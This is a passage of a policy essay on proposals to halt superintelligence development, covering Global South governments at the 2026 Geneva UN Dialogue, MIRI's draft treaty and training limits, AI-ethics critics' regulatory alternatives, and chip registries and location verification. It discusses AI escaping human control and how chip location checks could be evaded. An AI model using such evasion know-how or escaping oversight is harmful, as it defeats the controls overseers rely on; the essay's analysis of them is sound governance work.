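A decolonial defender of a halt could put more weight on the objection to experimenting on people without their consent. If a superintelligence would endanger everyone, a company trying to build one in California is exposing all Kenyans to the risk without asking them. A halt would restrain the metropole on their behalf. The defender could add that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have more power over other countries than any cloud company has now.

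This argument persuades only people who think the danger is real. Effoduh and Mudeyi complain that the "moral anxieties of the Global North" already dominate AI ethics, and they might well count human extinction as one of those anxieties. They do not call for a halt, and neither do Mohamed and colleagues or Tiwari and Siddiqui, though all three groups supply part of the case for one.

*Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) starts instead from catastrophic risk and considers how countries in the Global South could influence the rules, for instance by hosting data centers. It points to their cheaper land and to the Amazon and Microsoft facilities in South Africa, and it uses an estimate that training the most capable models of the time required a data center of at least 10 megawatts. Its argument is about bargaining power and is not a decolonial defense of a halt.

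The findings on ownership weaken it, because Washington could pressure those facilities through Amazon and Microsoft. But an enforced halt would make even modest data centers important. Ten megawatts could power about 7,000 H100s, allowing for cooling and other equipment, and at full speed those chips would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in less than two days. South Africa's government could refuse to admit foreign inspectors to a data center of that size, which gives it something to bargain with when the United States and China want every large cluster worldwide declared.

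## Governments outside the leading AI powers and who would write the rules

South Africa could use its data centers to bargain over inspections, but by then the United States and China would probably have written the agreement. This objection from exclusion concerns standing, the right to take part in decisions that bind you. A government can raise it while agreeing that superintelligence is dangerous and that a strict limit makes sense.

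In international law, a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Halt plans strain that principle because members would withhold AI chips from countries that stayed outside. Countries that joined would still have little control over the rules. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China must agree before the Executive Council can act, and either can veto the decisions of its technical staff. They may invite other members to join their debates and see sensitive information, but not to vote. Other members do benefit financially, since only council members pay for the agreement's regular budget.

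Scher and colleagues leave the council's later membership to negotiation. They expect countries with large economies or armed forces to join the agreement only if it serves their interests, so these countries would have bargaining power. India would therefore have a reasonable chance of a seat, while Malawi would have almost none.

### How the training limit would affect a latecomer

MIRI's draft agreement would limit training to 10^24 operations, which DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B exceeded four- or fivefold. A Brazilian laboratory that tried to train a similar model in the same way after the agreement took effect would break the rules, while DeepSeek and OpenAI could keep using theirs. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025, and their draft does not require anyone to delete them.

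They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for a limit below what the leading powers already have. The AI draft requires no comparable sacrifice of existing models. Even the naval treaty caused resentment, because it allowed Japan only three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

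The Brazilian laboratory could still download both models in the example, which are open-weight, and train them further. The draft permits up to 10^23 operations of further training on models that predate the agreement. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter, the laboratory could train it on roughly 45 billion more tokens without approval, or 450 billion with approval. Either amount would be plenty to teach the model Brazilian law.

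Training methods have also historically become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a laboratory using the methods of spring 2026 could have matched DeepSeek-R1 without exceeding the limit. A latecomer's main disadvantage is that it could not match the strongest commercial models, which took far more computation to train and whose owners do not release the parameters. A Brazilian company could rent access to one but could not build a competitor, and the restrictions on research would stop better methods from gradually closing the gap.

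Even for a smaller model, American and Chinese inspectors would have to visit the Brazilian laboratory and approve any training run above 10^22 operations in writing, and either country's inspectors could refuse. Brazilian inspectors would have no such power over a training run in Texas. The technical staff could exempt harmless projects, such as medical software, from the limit, but the American or Chinese government could veto the exemption.

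Advocates of a halt want no country exempt, so they would not give latecomers a higher limit. Governments could make the rule more equal by deleting the leaders' largest models, but customers in poorer countries would then lose services they already use. A sensible Brazilian government might well prefer MIRI's draft to deleting those models, but it would object that two other governments had made the choice.

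### What governments asked for in New Delhi and Geneva

In February 2026, India hosted the first major international AI summit held in the Global South. Delegates wanted commitments on data rules, training programs, national computing infrastructure and multilateral institutions, according to Digital Watch's *Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance Morning Session Part 1*. Prime Minister Narendra Modi was optimistic, while Brazil spoke during a more cautious part of the meeting that dealt with risks such as digital domination. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* lists Brazil, India, Kenya and South Africa among fourteen countries that had offered institutions to a UN-backed network for building AI skills and expertise. The delegates were asking for more AI, and the countries offering institutions were preparing for it.

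That summer, the United Nations held a larger forum, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended. The General Assembly had set up the Dialogue by consensus the year before, and the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes it as open to every member state.

Uruguay spoke for the G77 and China, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries. *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' machine-generated transcript of the first day, records Uruguay's representative calling AI "first and foremost a development issue". The group wanted technology transfer, stronger universities and regulators, and new ways to pay for them. It also argued that AI governance would fail if only countries with advanced technology shaped it. Kenya's minister asked for affordable compute and a meaningful part in setting standards,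 and warned that the Global South might otherwise bear "risks and harms they did not create".

The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* records similar requests on the second day. India's minister of state for external affairs said the Global South had to close its capacity gaps before it could participate meaningfully in governance. Pakistan's minister defined inclusion as "a voice in writing the rules". Indonesia's principle was "capacity before compliance". A halt would reverse that order, since a country would have to register its chips and obey the training limits whether or not it had received anything yet.

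The African Union had adopted its own continental strategy in 2024. As Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe it, the strategy is not binding and sorts the risks of AI into four groups:

- environmental damage
- system-level problems such as bias and poor data protection
- structural problems such as unemployment
- threats to African values, including misinformation and the loss of native knowledge

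Loss of control over a very capable AI is not among them. But African legislators do not object to regulation itself. Okolo and Raji mention bills in Nigeria and Kenya, and the Kenyan one would introduce licenses for AI and robotics.

No government speaking in the Geneva plenaries called for a ban on superintelligence. Luxembourg's prime minister used the word "superintelligence" once, for something that might follow today's AI agents. The United States and China, which would write MIRI's rules, did not ask for a halt either. The American representative said that only voluntary cooperation with industry was agile enough for AI security, and China's industry minister spoke of balancing development and safety.

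Other bans did come up. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted international law to prohibit weapons that select and kill people without human control. Civil-society groups asked for several bans, including on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that adds to chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

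Eswatini perhaps came closest to the concerns behind a halt. Its prime minister said that nobody should let AI systems determine their own growth path outside clear human authority, and that auditable rules were needed because voluntary principles were not enough. Bahrain said it was leading early work on a study for a global treaty on AI risks. Either position could lead to a limit on self-improving AI, though neither government proposed one. By contrast, the vice president of El Salvador, which co-chaired the meeting, said the challenge was to build frameworks of trust, not to slow technological progress.

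Governments' silence about superintelligence is weak evidence that they would oppose a ban. Most ministers had three minutes to speak, and the official theme of their session was how to spread the benefits of AI. The session ended before all the delegations had spoken, and neither Brazil nor South Africa addressed the plenaries. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa both signed the September call for mandatory testing, which went further than Kenya's minister had requested in Geneva.

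The claim that every country has a right to develop AI is harder to reconcile with a halt. Zambia and China founded the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. Speaking for the group, Zambia's ambassador said all countries had an equal right to "design, develop, deploy, and use AI", and China's industry minister said much the same. An advocate of a halt could answer that an equal limit on new training respects an equal right. But the group also wants each country to choose its own path of development, which leaves little room for limits that two other governments can set and change.

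These governments mainly want access to AI and a vote on its rules. Those demands differ from a demand for a halt and from the decolonial view that new data centers can do further harm. Uganda's minister complained that Africa had less than 1% of the world's AI compute and wanted AI to help the Ugandan economy reach $500 billion by 2040. The head of Libya's Presidential Council compared African data to natural resources that Africans had refused to give away. His comparison resembles the critique of data colonialism, but he was asking for a larger share of the industry.

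These governments took part in the Geneva Dialogue but had no power to bind anyone. India's minister called it "a deciding forum", yet its main product was a summary by the two chairs. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the chairs' four areas of emerging agreement: development, unequal access to infrastructure and skills, human rights, and international cooperation. MIRI's council, by contrast, would have real power over chips but only two seats. Before the meeting, IT-Online emphasized that developing countries would take part with full standing and "not as observers", whereas Plan A would give them observer status.

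### A choice among blocs

Eleven days after the Geneva meeting opened, President Xi Jinping presented a China-led body for AI cooperation at a conference in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang had proposed such an organization there a year earlier. According to Schoemaker's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026), China aimed the new body explicitly at the Global South and described it as inclusive. In Geneva, China's industry minister had promoted Chinese open-source models and promised to help other countries develop AI, but he proposed no limit on advanced AI.

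Schoemaker, who works on digital governance at the Geneva Graduate Institute, compares the Chinese body with three other approaches. The first is the UN Dialogue. The second is a proposal that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published on 14 July for an American standards body, funded by AI companies, that would examine frontier models before they reached the US market. The third is Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on chips, compute and critical minerals. Schoemaker thinks the four approaches may really be three, because Hassabis's proposal fits well with Pax Silica.

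According to Schoemaker, countries that are unlikely ever to host a frontier laboratory are now being asked to choose whose approach to support. Because they are offered so few options, choosing a bloc seems to be all they can do. Schoemaker connects this to a habit of treating one disputed forecast about AI as settled, and then concluding that there is no time for ordinary rules. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, regard the UN meeting as a rare opportunity because countries have fewer and fewer other ways to cooperate.

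Part of Schoemaker's criticism applies to a halt, because its advocates also want governments to accept hard terms because of a forecast. But Scher and colleagues argue from a 10% chance of extinction and do not claim certainty. They also deny that superintelligence is inevitable, since a halt would be pointless if it were. Like Schoemaker, they think people can still decide how the technology develops.

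However, a halt could leave smaller countries with even less choice. A government that dislikes Washington's terms can now try Beijing, or vice versa. Smaller countries have benefited from this kind of rivalry before. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, and the Soviet Union later financed it. If Washington and Beijing jointly controlled the supply of AI chips, a country in Egypt's position could not turn to a rival supplier.

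Schoemaker may overstate how far countries have to choose today. El Salvador joined Pax Silica the same year it co-chaired the UN Dialogue. Kenya belongs to the UN's capacity-building network alongside China, and its president signed the September call with European leaders. Governments can combine such memberships as long as none is exclusive. Pax Silica could become exclusive, because Schoemaker describes its membership as conditional on geopolitical alignment.

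### Researchers who want their governments to take advanced AI seriously

Some researchers from the Global South think general concern about AI is not enough. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) urge everyone who cares about people in these countries to use whatever influence they have over the development of the most advanced systems. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, an African AI safety research program where two of the other four authors have also worked. He co-wrote the 2023 paper on how Global South countries could use data centers to influence the rules.

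They use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that match or exceed people at economically valuable tasks. They expect such systems to pursue long-term goals with little human help and to arrive within five to ten years. This is a lower threshold than superintelligence, so the dangers they describe could come earlier.

Abungu and colleagues understand why governments have paid little attention. Poverty, armed conflict and weak institutions already take up most of their time and money. But technology from abroad can spread before a government is ready for it. In Myanmar, the share of people with internet access rose from less than 1% in 2011 to about 44% by 2020. The internet brought information and new ways to earn money, but people also used it to spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence.

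Their most detailed argument is economic. Many poorer countries have grown by selling cheap labor to the rest of the world, in factories and in services such as telemarketing and IT support. If AI can do the service work for less, companies may bring it back to rich countries and automate it. Robots could later have the same effect on manufacturing. The poorer countries would then lose export income, while most of the profits from automation would go to the countries that own the AI.

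Abungu and colleagues also expect AI to make wars more destructive, which matters especially in Africa, where around 31 conflicts involving states were under way in 2020. AI could help repressive governments stay in power, manipulate people who place great trust in technology, and further marginalize local cultures. Nobody has a foolproof way to make the most advanced models act on good values, so they think a catastrophe is possible, up to human extinction.

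Only this last danger requires an AI to escape human control. A finance minister who finds extinction far-fetched could still worry about call-center jobs, so the paper is more persuasive to governments than a warning about superintelligence alone. The economic forecast is uncertain, though, because the same technology could raise productivity in poorer countries, as most of the ministers in Geneva hoped.

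Abungu and colleagues ask for influence over AI development, not a halt, but their argument affects which halt a government might prefer. Plan A would pause development only after AI reaches the level of the best human experts, so workers in Nairobi or Manila would face the full competition the paper describes, with a promised share of the wealth as compensation. MIRI's limits would stop development much earlier, although companies could keep automating jobs with the models they already have. A government that shared these concerns and also wanted a say might therefore do best under the treaty text on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which combines strict limits with a vote for every member.

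The UN's new scientific panel, which has 40 members from around the world, gave delegates in Geneva a similar warning. One co-chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told them there was still no technical guarantee that AI would follow human instructions or laws. The other, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said most of the delegates' countries could not yet test or audit AI systems, and urged them not to wait for certainty. The panel made no policy recommendations.

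In its speech that day, the G77 welcomed the panel's report as confirmation that computing power and expertise were too concentrated, but it did not address Bengio's warning about control. Governments can discuss that warning at the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, which Saint Kitts and Nevis will co-chair with South Korea.

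## AI-ethics critics who want strong regulation but not security enforcement

Most of the governments that spoke in Geneva wanted more AI, whereas AI-ethics critics generally want less of it, or different kinds. These critics would rely on the sort of law that already governs factories, aircraft and employers. Some of them reject general AI more firmly than the advocates of a halt do. They distrust the talk of emergency, and the companies and safety organizations responsible for most of it.

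### Systems that nobody can test

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, rejects artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a goal. AGI usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people can, so it would be less capable than superintelligence. The paper is best known for tracing the seven overlapping movements that "TESCREAL" stands for, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, back to twentieth-century eugenics. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan doubts that the label explains much.

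Gebru and Torres's argument about safety does not depend on the history. A company that sells software for finding tumors on X-rays can test it on X-rays, and a hospital can tell when someone uses it for something else. A system meant to do anything has no defined set of uses to test. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their paper, quotes them as saying that "one cannot design appropriate tests" for such a system. They call these systems unscoped and want researchers to build well-scoped ones instead.

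Taken literally, this is stricter than the October 2025 statement, which would lift the ban once scientists broadly agreed on how to build superintelligence safely. If nobody can test a system without a defined scope, scientists will never have good grounds for that agreement.

One could reply that a laptop has no defined scope of use either. Regulators test the products that contain computers, such as aircraft and heart monitors, and they could approve a general model in the same way, use by use. This works less well for an AI agent, which chooses its own intermediate steps and may do things nobody anticipated when regulators approved it.

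Gebru and Torres also object to how companies talk about safety. In the abstract on the website of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they accuse the movement to build AGI of harming marginalized groups and centralizing power while using the language of safety. By warning of extinction, a company can present itself as humanity's guardian while selling unsafe products. This is a fair complaint about some companies, but it applies poorly to a halt, which would forbid those companies from building the technology at all.

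### Arms races and safety standards

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety organizations use a supposed arms race with China and "speculative" existential risks to loosen the standards that keep military AI systems safe. Both work at the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies. The tactic they describe resembles securitization, except that the emergency is used to set aside rules that restrain AI developers.

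Khlaaf and Myers West take nuclear engineering as their model. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power, was a pioneer of formal risk analysis. He wanted engineers to estimate how likely a technology is to kill people, and society to decide how much of that risk to accept. He considered it a sign of autocracy when experts decided the acceptable risk themselves. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. The United States set safety limits even during an arms race with the Soviet Union, and Khlaaf and Myers West see no reason to abandon the practice now.

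Once a limit is set, engineers need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system stays within that limit in a particular setting. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies have borrowed the term and changed its meaning. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for instance, uses a safety case to help set a target, whereas in engineering the target comes first. AI companies also rely on "red-teaming", or trying to provoke a model into harmful output. This can expose faults, but it cannot show that a weapons system fails rarely enough.

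Engineers grade safety equipment by how often it fails when someone needs it. The strictest grade allows at most one failure in 10,000, and the loosest one in ten. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues tested models on questions that people find easy. The five best models averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, so they failed more often than even the loosest grade permits. The comparison is rough because the exam's questions were built from ones that some model had already got wrong. Still, it supports the view that a high average score does not make a model dependable.

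Errors also accumulate when one system feeds another. If three linked systems are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the whole chain is right only about 73% of the time. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Israeli forces in Gaza, which used general models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls while identifying targets. Another program used cell-tower data to estimate how many civilians were nearby, so it did not count children without phones or anyone whose phone was off.

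Recent evidence has weakened one of their technical claims, that the networks behind today's models cannot solve tasks outside their training data. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in computer science. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The case for safety engineering still holds, since a brilliant system can also be unreliable. But the proof makes it harder to dismiss warnings about much more capable AI as speculation.

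Khlaaf and Myers West also have stronger evidence about arms-race talk than about existential risk. They quote Vice President JD Vance, who said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, but he was dismissing the warnings rather than exploiting them. The charge of exploiting them better fits another source they cite, an article by Hendrycks and Schmidt that combines fear of superintelligence with support for continued American competition. MIRI's draft agreement would stop both American and Chinese developers, but it would let armies keep using their existing models, which is the problem Khlaaf and Myers West are writing about.

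In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced a partnership with a defense laboratory. Khlaaf (2025) welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate the risks of military AI, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear systems before they were ready, and asked for evaluators independent of industry. Khlaaf worries that a security agency will be too lenient, unlike civil libertarians, who mostly fear that it will be too intrusive.

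### Whose estimate of the risk

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the social effects of automated systems, is more conciliatory. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously. They object to treating AGI as inevitable and argue that policy can promote or avoid it, and advocates of a halt would agree.

The main disagreement is about how to calculate expected harm. Loi and colleagues criticize longtermists for multiplying a small chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people, which makes any violation of rights today count for little. MIRI's argument does not depend on future generations, because a 10% chance of killing everyone now alive means about 800 million expected deaths. Loi and colleagues also object that such percentages are polled opinions, not measured frequencies,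 and this objection does apply to MIRI.

Whether the work would exceed Starr's limit depends heavily on the risk estimate. If the 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, each person would face about a 1% chance of death every year, a hundred times the upper limit he suggested for nuclear power. Even a total risk of 0.1% over the same period would reach the limit. A democratic body that used the method Khlaaf and Myers West recommend, and accepted even a small fraction of the risk that experts reported to MIRI's side, would therefore have to stop the work. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably refuse to use the estimate, because nobody has traced the causes and failures that a proper risk analysis requires. But when someone applies to run a nuclear reactor, the lack of such an analysis normally counts against them.

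Loi and colleagues describe another route to catastrophe, in which human rights violations could erode democracy and so weaken cooperation between countries until they could not deal with threats to everyone's survival. If so, governments that enforced a halt abusively might destroy the institutions the halt relied on. Loi and colleagues concede that this argument needs more empirical research.

### The laws they would use instead

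AI-ethics critics already have a fairly full list of regulatory proposals. In Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, a group of human-rights advocates asks governments to apply existing human-rights law, make transparency mandatory and give injured people a remedy. They object that recent AI laws exempt the most harmful uses, partly on grounds of national security. Loi and colleagues want organizations to assess how an AI system would affect people's fundamental rights. The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) adds competition law, labor standards and limits on construction.

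The table sets out what each tool could do about superintelligence, which is not what most of these critics designed them for.

| Tool | What critics propose | Likely effect on an attempt to build superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Product safety | Proof that a system meets an agreed limit on risk for a stated use (Khlaaf and Myers West) | Keeps untested models out of hospitals and weapons, but not out of a company's own research |
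| Liability | Courts and oversight bodies that can order a remedy (Just Security) | Discourages harms that leave behind someone to sue and a company able to pay |
| Data rights | Community control of data that people have agreed to share (Just Security) | Potentially severe, if developers needed consent for everything they trained on |
| Labor rights | Direct employment, living wages and room for unions at federally funded data centers (AI Now Institute) | Slightly higher costs |
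| Competition law | Keeping cloud companies out of the market for general models, and chip designers from investing in AI developers (AI Now Institute) | Less money for the leading developers, but possibly more of them racing |
| Building limits | Local, state and national moratoriums on new data centers (AI Now Institute) | Slower growth in compute, with existing chips still running |

The preference for regulating AI by its use extends beyond AI ethics. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) also recommends sector-specific rules over a framework borrowed from nuclear non-proliferation. The commentary carries a disclaimer distinguishing its views from those of the US Defense Department.

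### Stopping the buildings

AI Now's toolkit aims to stop, slow or restrict the construction of data centers in the United States, the same buildings that a halt would affect. AI Now Institute objects to their water and electricity use, pollution, higher utility bills, tax breaks and small number of permanent jobs, but does not include superintelligence among its reasons. At least ten states lose more than $100 million a year in tax revenue to data centers.

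The measures begin with towns and counties. Groton, Connecticut, adopted a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned any larger than 12,500. By December 2025, local opposition had defeated at least 13 projects in Indiana. Local Progress (2026) has since adapted the toolkit into a memo for its members in local government.

Forty-four organizations endorsed the first version, which covered only local and state policy, including the digital-rights group Electronic Privacy Information Center and Public Citizen. Public Citizen also backs *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* and its call for a ban on superintelligence, so at least one group sees no conflict between the two campaigns.

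Land-use law is a crude way to control AI, though. Groton would allow a 12,500-square-foot building, which could hold between 6,000 and 7,000 H100s if half the space went to cooling and other equipment and each cabinet of 32 chips needed 30 square feet. At full speed, those chips would pass MIRI's training limit in about two days.

AI Now also warns that a local moratorium may simply push construction into the next county. One project met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line to Mississippi, where its pollution still reaches the same residents. AI Now therefore recommends a national moratorium until public protections are in place. Advocates of a halt, such as MIRI, apply the same reasoning to countries, which leads them to seek a treaty. AI Now's toolkit covers only the United States, but a company that could not build in Mississippi might well build in India, as Tiwari and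 Siddiqui fear.

### Three claims that do not fit together

Many people who dislike both general AI and security agencies would be tempted to accept all of these claims:

- Governments should make sure that nobody anywhere builds general AI.
- No coercive global enforcement is acceptable.
- Rules in willing countries are not enough to stop it.

Accepting any two of these claims means rejecting the third. A critic could avoid the conflict by softening the first into a moral judgment that building general AI is wrong whether or not anyone can prevent it. That view is coherent, but it offers governments no response to a country that goes ahead. None of these critics has addressed the problem directly, so their answers must be inferred.

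Gebru and Torres come closest to the first claim, and would probably deny the last. In Jaiswal's summary, they treat the pursuit of AGI as the project of a wealthy, closely connected community, backed by tens of billions of dollars from current and former billionaires. If American regulators cut off the money, the project might collapse. That outcome was more plausible when a few American laboratories were far ahead. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese model available for download was only about three months behind the best closed models on the market. There is little reason to think Chinese companies would stop, though they might slow down without American rivals to learn from.

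Gebru and Torres could also say that nobody will succeed in building AGI, and that the harm comes from the failed attempts. Willing countries would then only need to protect people from those attempts. But this answer relies on AI staying limited, when AI systems are already proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A system could also be dangerous without meeting anyone's definition of AGI.

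Khlaaf and Myers West would more likely give up the first claim. They want nobody to use a general model in a weapon or a power station without showing that it is safe enough for that job, but they do not ask for a worldwide ban on such models. This would leave a gap before deployment, since a company could train a very capable model and use it privately to speed up its own AI research without ever submitting it for approval.

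Loi and colleagues would probably leave the first claim to voters and parliaments. But the German parliament can avoid AGI only for Germany. If an American company then built a system that endangered everyone, Germans would bear the risk they had voted against. AlgorithmWatch demands that AI policy have democratic legitimacy, and that demand would count against the company at least as much as against a treaty.

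The human-rights advocates writing for Just Security have some room to deny the claim about enforcement, because human-rights law allows coercion if it has a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. They also cite a 2024 UN resolution that calls on states to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law", which would clearly include a system that nobody could control.

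Given how close the leading laboratories now are, a worldwide rule permitting only well-scoped systems seems the answer with the fewest drawbacks for a critic who wants nobody to build general AI. It would still be uncomfortable, because the critic would share MIRI's goal and would have to say what should happen to a country that refused to comply. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that the inspectors MIRI wants would have trouble telling harmless AI from dangerous AI, and the worldwide rule would face the same problem.

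### Open law and its limits

The best defense of the AI-ethics position is that regulating companies through open law is fundamentally different from enforcement by spies or soldiers. A town council that refuses a permit acts under published rules, usually after a public hearing that reporters can attend. The company can appeal, and voters can replace the council. A government that secretly sabotages a foreign data center allows none of this. A military strike could also kill people, whereas refusing a permit costs a company money.

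Regulation under open law is still coercive. The AI Now Institute wants regulators to be able to revoke permits and impose fines large enough to hurt the world's richest companies, and a company that ignored them would eventually face the police. But unlike security enforcement, open regulation lets people outside the agency see what it is doing and challenge it.

Parts of a treaty can also be enforced through open law that courts can review. The US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors to get a warrant if a plant's owner refuses them entry. Federal prosecutors later used the same law against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of a woman having an affair with Bond's husband. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned her conviction, holding that the law did not cover such an ordinary local crime. Function creep can happen under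 open law, but in this case a court was able to correct it.

The case for regulation without security enforcement is weaker for foreign projects. The European Union can set conditions for any company that wants to sell AI to Europeans, and many foreign companies will comply to keep their customers. It has no such leverage over a foreign government's own project, which may have nothing to sell. Sanctions, the denial of chips or the use of force might stop such a project, but ordinary regulation cannot.

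Even some of the critics' domestic proposals resemble the measures needed to enforce a halt. AI Now wants a federal agency to publish every data center's monthly energy use and its owners, including the ultimate parent company if the project receives federal support. A center that reported 73,000 megawatt-hours for a month would have averaged 100 megawatts, enough to run about 70,000 H100s. Inspectors enforcing a halt could use these records. Because the records would be public, no agency would gain power from knowing something the public did not, but a government planning sabotage could read them too.

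AI Now would also bar researchers using data centers on federal land from working on certain subjects, including weapons, surveillance, predictive policing and immigration enforcement. Many civil libertarians would like these restrictions. But somebody would have to check what the researchers were running, much as inspectors under a halt would check for forbidden training, and a later government could change the list of banned subjects.

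Khlaaf and Myers West complain that corporate secrecy and military classification together hide how military AI systems perform. An independent auditor of a targeting system would probably need a security clearance and might be allowed to publish a conclusion but not the evidence for it, in which case the public would have to trust someone the defense ministry had vetted.

In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, Khlaaf (2023) used the comparison with nuclear danger to argue for ordinary regulation. Khlaaf called the risk of extinction hypothetical and unproven but took nuclear power as a model for oversight. American nuclear plants operate under civil law, with public hearings and published inspection reports. They also have armed guards, federal inspectors permanently on site and FBI background checks for workers who enter sensitive areas without an escort.

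## How much chip tracking reveals, and how far it would have to spread

Advocates of a halt hope that inspectors could pay close attention to large data centers and almost none to the public, much as some workers at American nuclear plants undergo background checks but the households that use the electricity don't. Civil libertarians doubt that governments can track chips for long without also tracking people. Who is right depends on how governments track the chips and how small a computer they eventually have to track.

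### Registries, inspections and electricity records

A chip registry lists each chip's serial number, owner and location. Companies own most AI chips, so typical entries might show that a firm in Malaysia keeps 2,000 H100s in a particular building. The firm's competitors would like to have that information, and a foreign air force might use it to choose targets, but the entries contain nothing about the people who use the firm's services.

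Entries for small buyers can reveal more. If a newspaper bought two chips to run a private model, a government looking for the newspaper's sources would learn from the entry that the machine existed and where to find it. Governments following MIRI's companion treaty text would probably keep such a record.

A registry also becomes more personal when it covers people who rent chips. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, reports that Nvidia wants "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to name their customers and state how much capacity each one needs. Faisal connects this to the November 2026 export rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies, which sets a limit of 12 million points of processing performance, or roughly 750 H100s. To apply such a limit, a data center must know who its customers are and where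 they are headquartered. These lists go to a private company, and a customer in Kuala Lumpur has no obvious way to object.

Inspectors who only count chips learn little more than a registry would show. To enforce a halt, they would also have to find out what the chips are doing, which may expose a company's training methods or, in some designs, its customers' conversations. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who supports a pause and disclaims any legal expertise, points out that owners who expect an inspection can move chips beforehand. Rehman wants inspections at random or at very short notice. American law already allows unannounced inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated businesses, including gun shops and junkyards, so extending them to large data centers would not be radical.

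Electricity records could help officials find the largest clusters. Ten thousand H100s use 7 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 6,000 American homes. A utility can hardly overlook a customer of that size, and the record shows nothing about anyone's private life. A cluster at MIRI's limit of sixteen H100s draws about 11 kilowatts, which a busy restaurant can exceed, so its electricity use would not reveal it.

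### Timing a signal

A location check tests whether a chip is roughly where its owner claims. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures how long the exchange takes.

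A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the chip's reply reaches the server after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away, because the round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds. A radio link, which is 50 percent faster than fiber, would extend the limit to only 1,500 kilometers.

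Winding cables and busy equipment slow the reply and make a chip seem farther away than it is, so an honest owner with a poor connection may fail the check. A smuggler can add delay but cannot remove it, so passing the check would require stealing the chip's secret key and having another device answer in its place. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law calls delay-based methods complex and often unreliable for finding precise locations.

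Locating chips more precisely requires servers closer to them. To place a chip within 50 miles, a server must receive its reply in about 0.8 milliseconds. IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. Five hundred servers would cost $12.5 million a year, roughly the price of 400 H100s, so cost is not much of an objection.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* puts the accuracy of such checks at about 50 miles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with a 50-mile radius around central Singapore covers the whole country and parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. The check therefore does not identify the building a chip is in, and it does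 not show what the chip is being used for.

This makes location checks the least intrusive of the four methods but also inadequate for enforcing a halt. Ten thousand chips in one building would give much the same replies as ten thousand scattered around a city, although only the first group could easily train a large model. A chip that does not reply may have been smuggled, or it may be broken or unplugged, so someone has to go and look. Scher and colleagues also expect some owners to avoid software updates that would allow remote checks. They conclude that inspectors need to know where the chips are and have physical access to them.

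### The Chip Security Act

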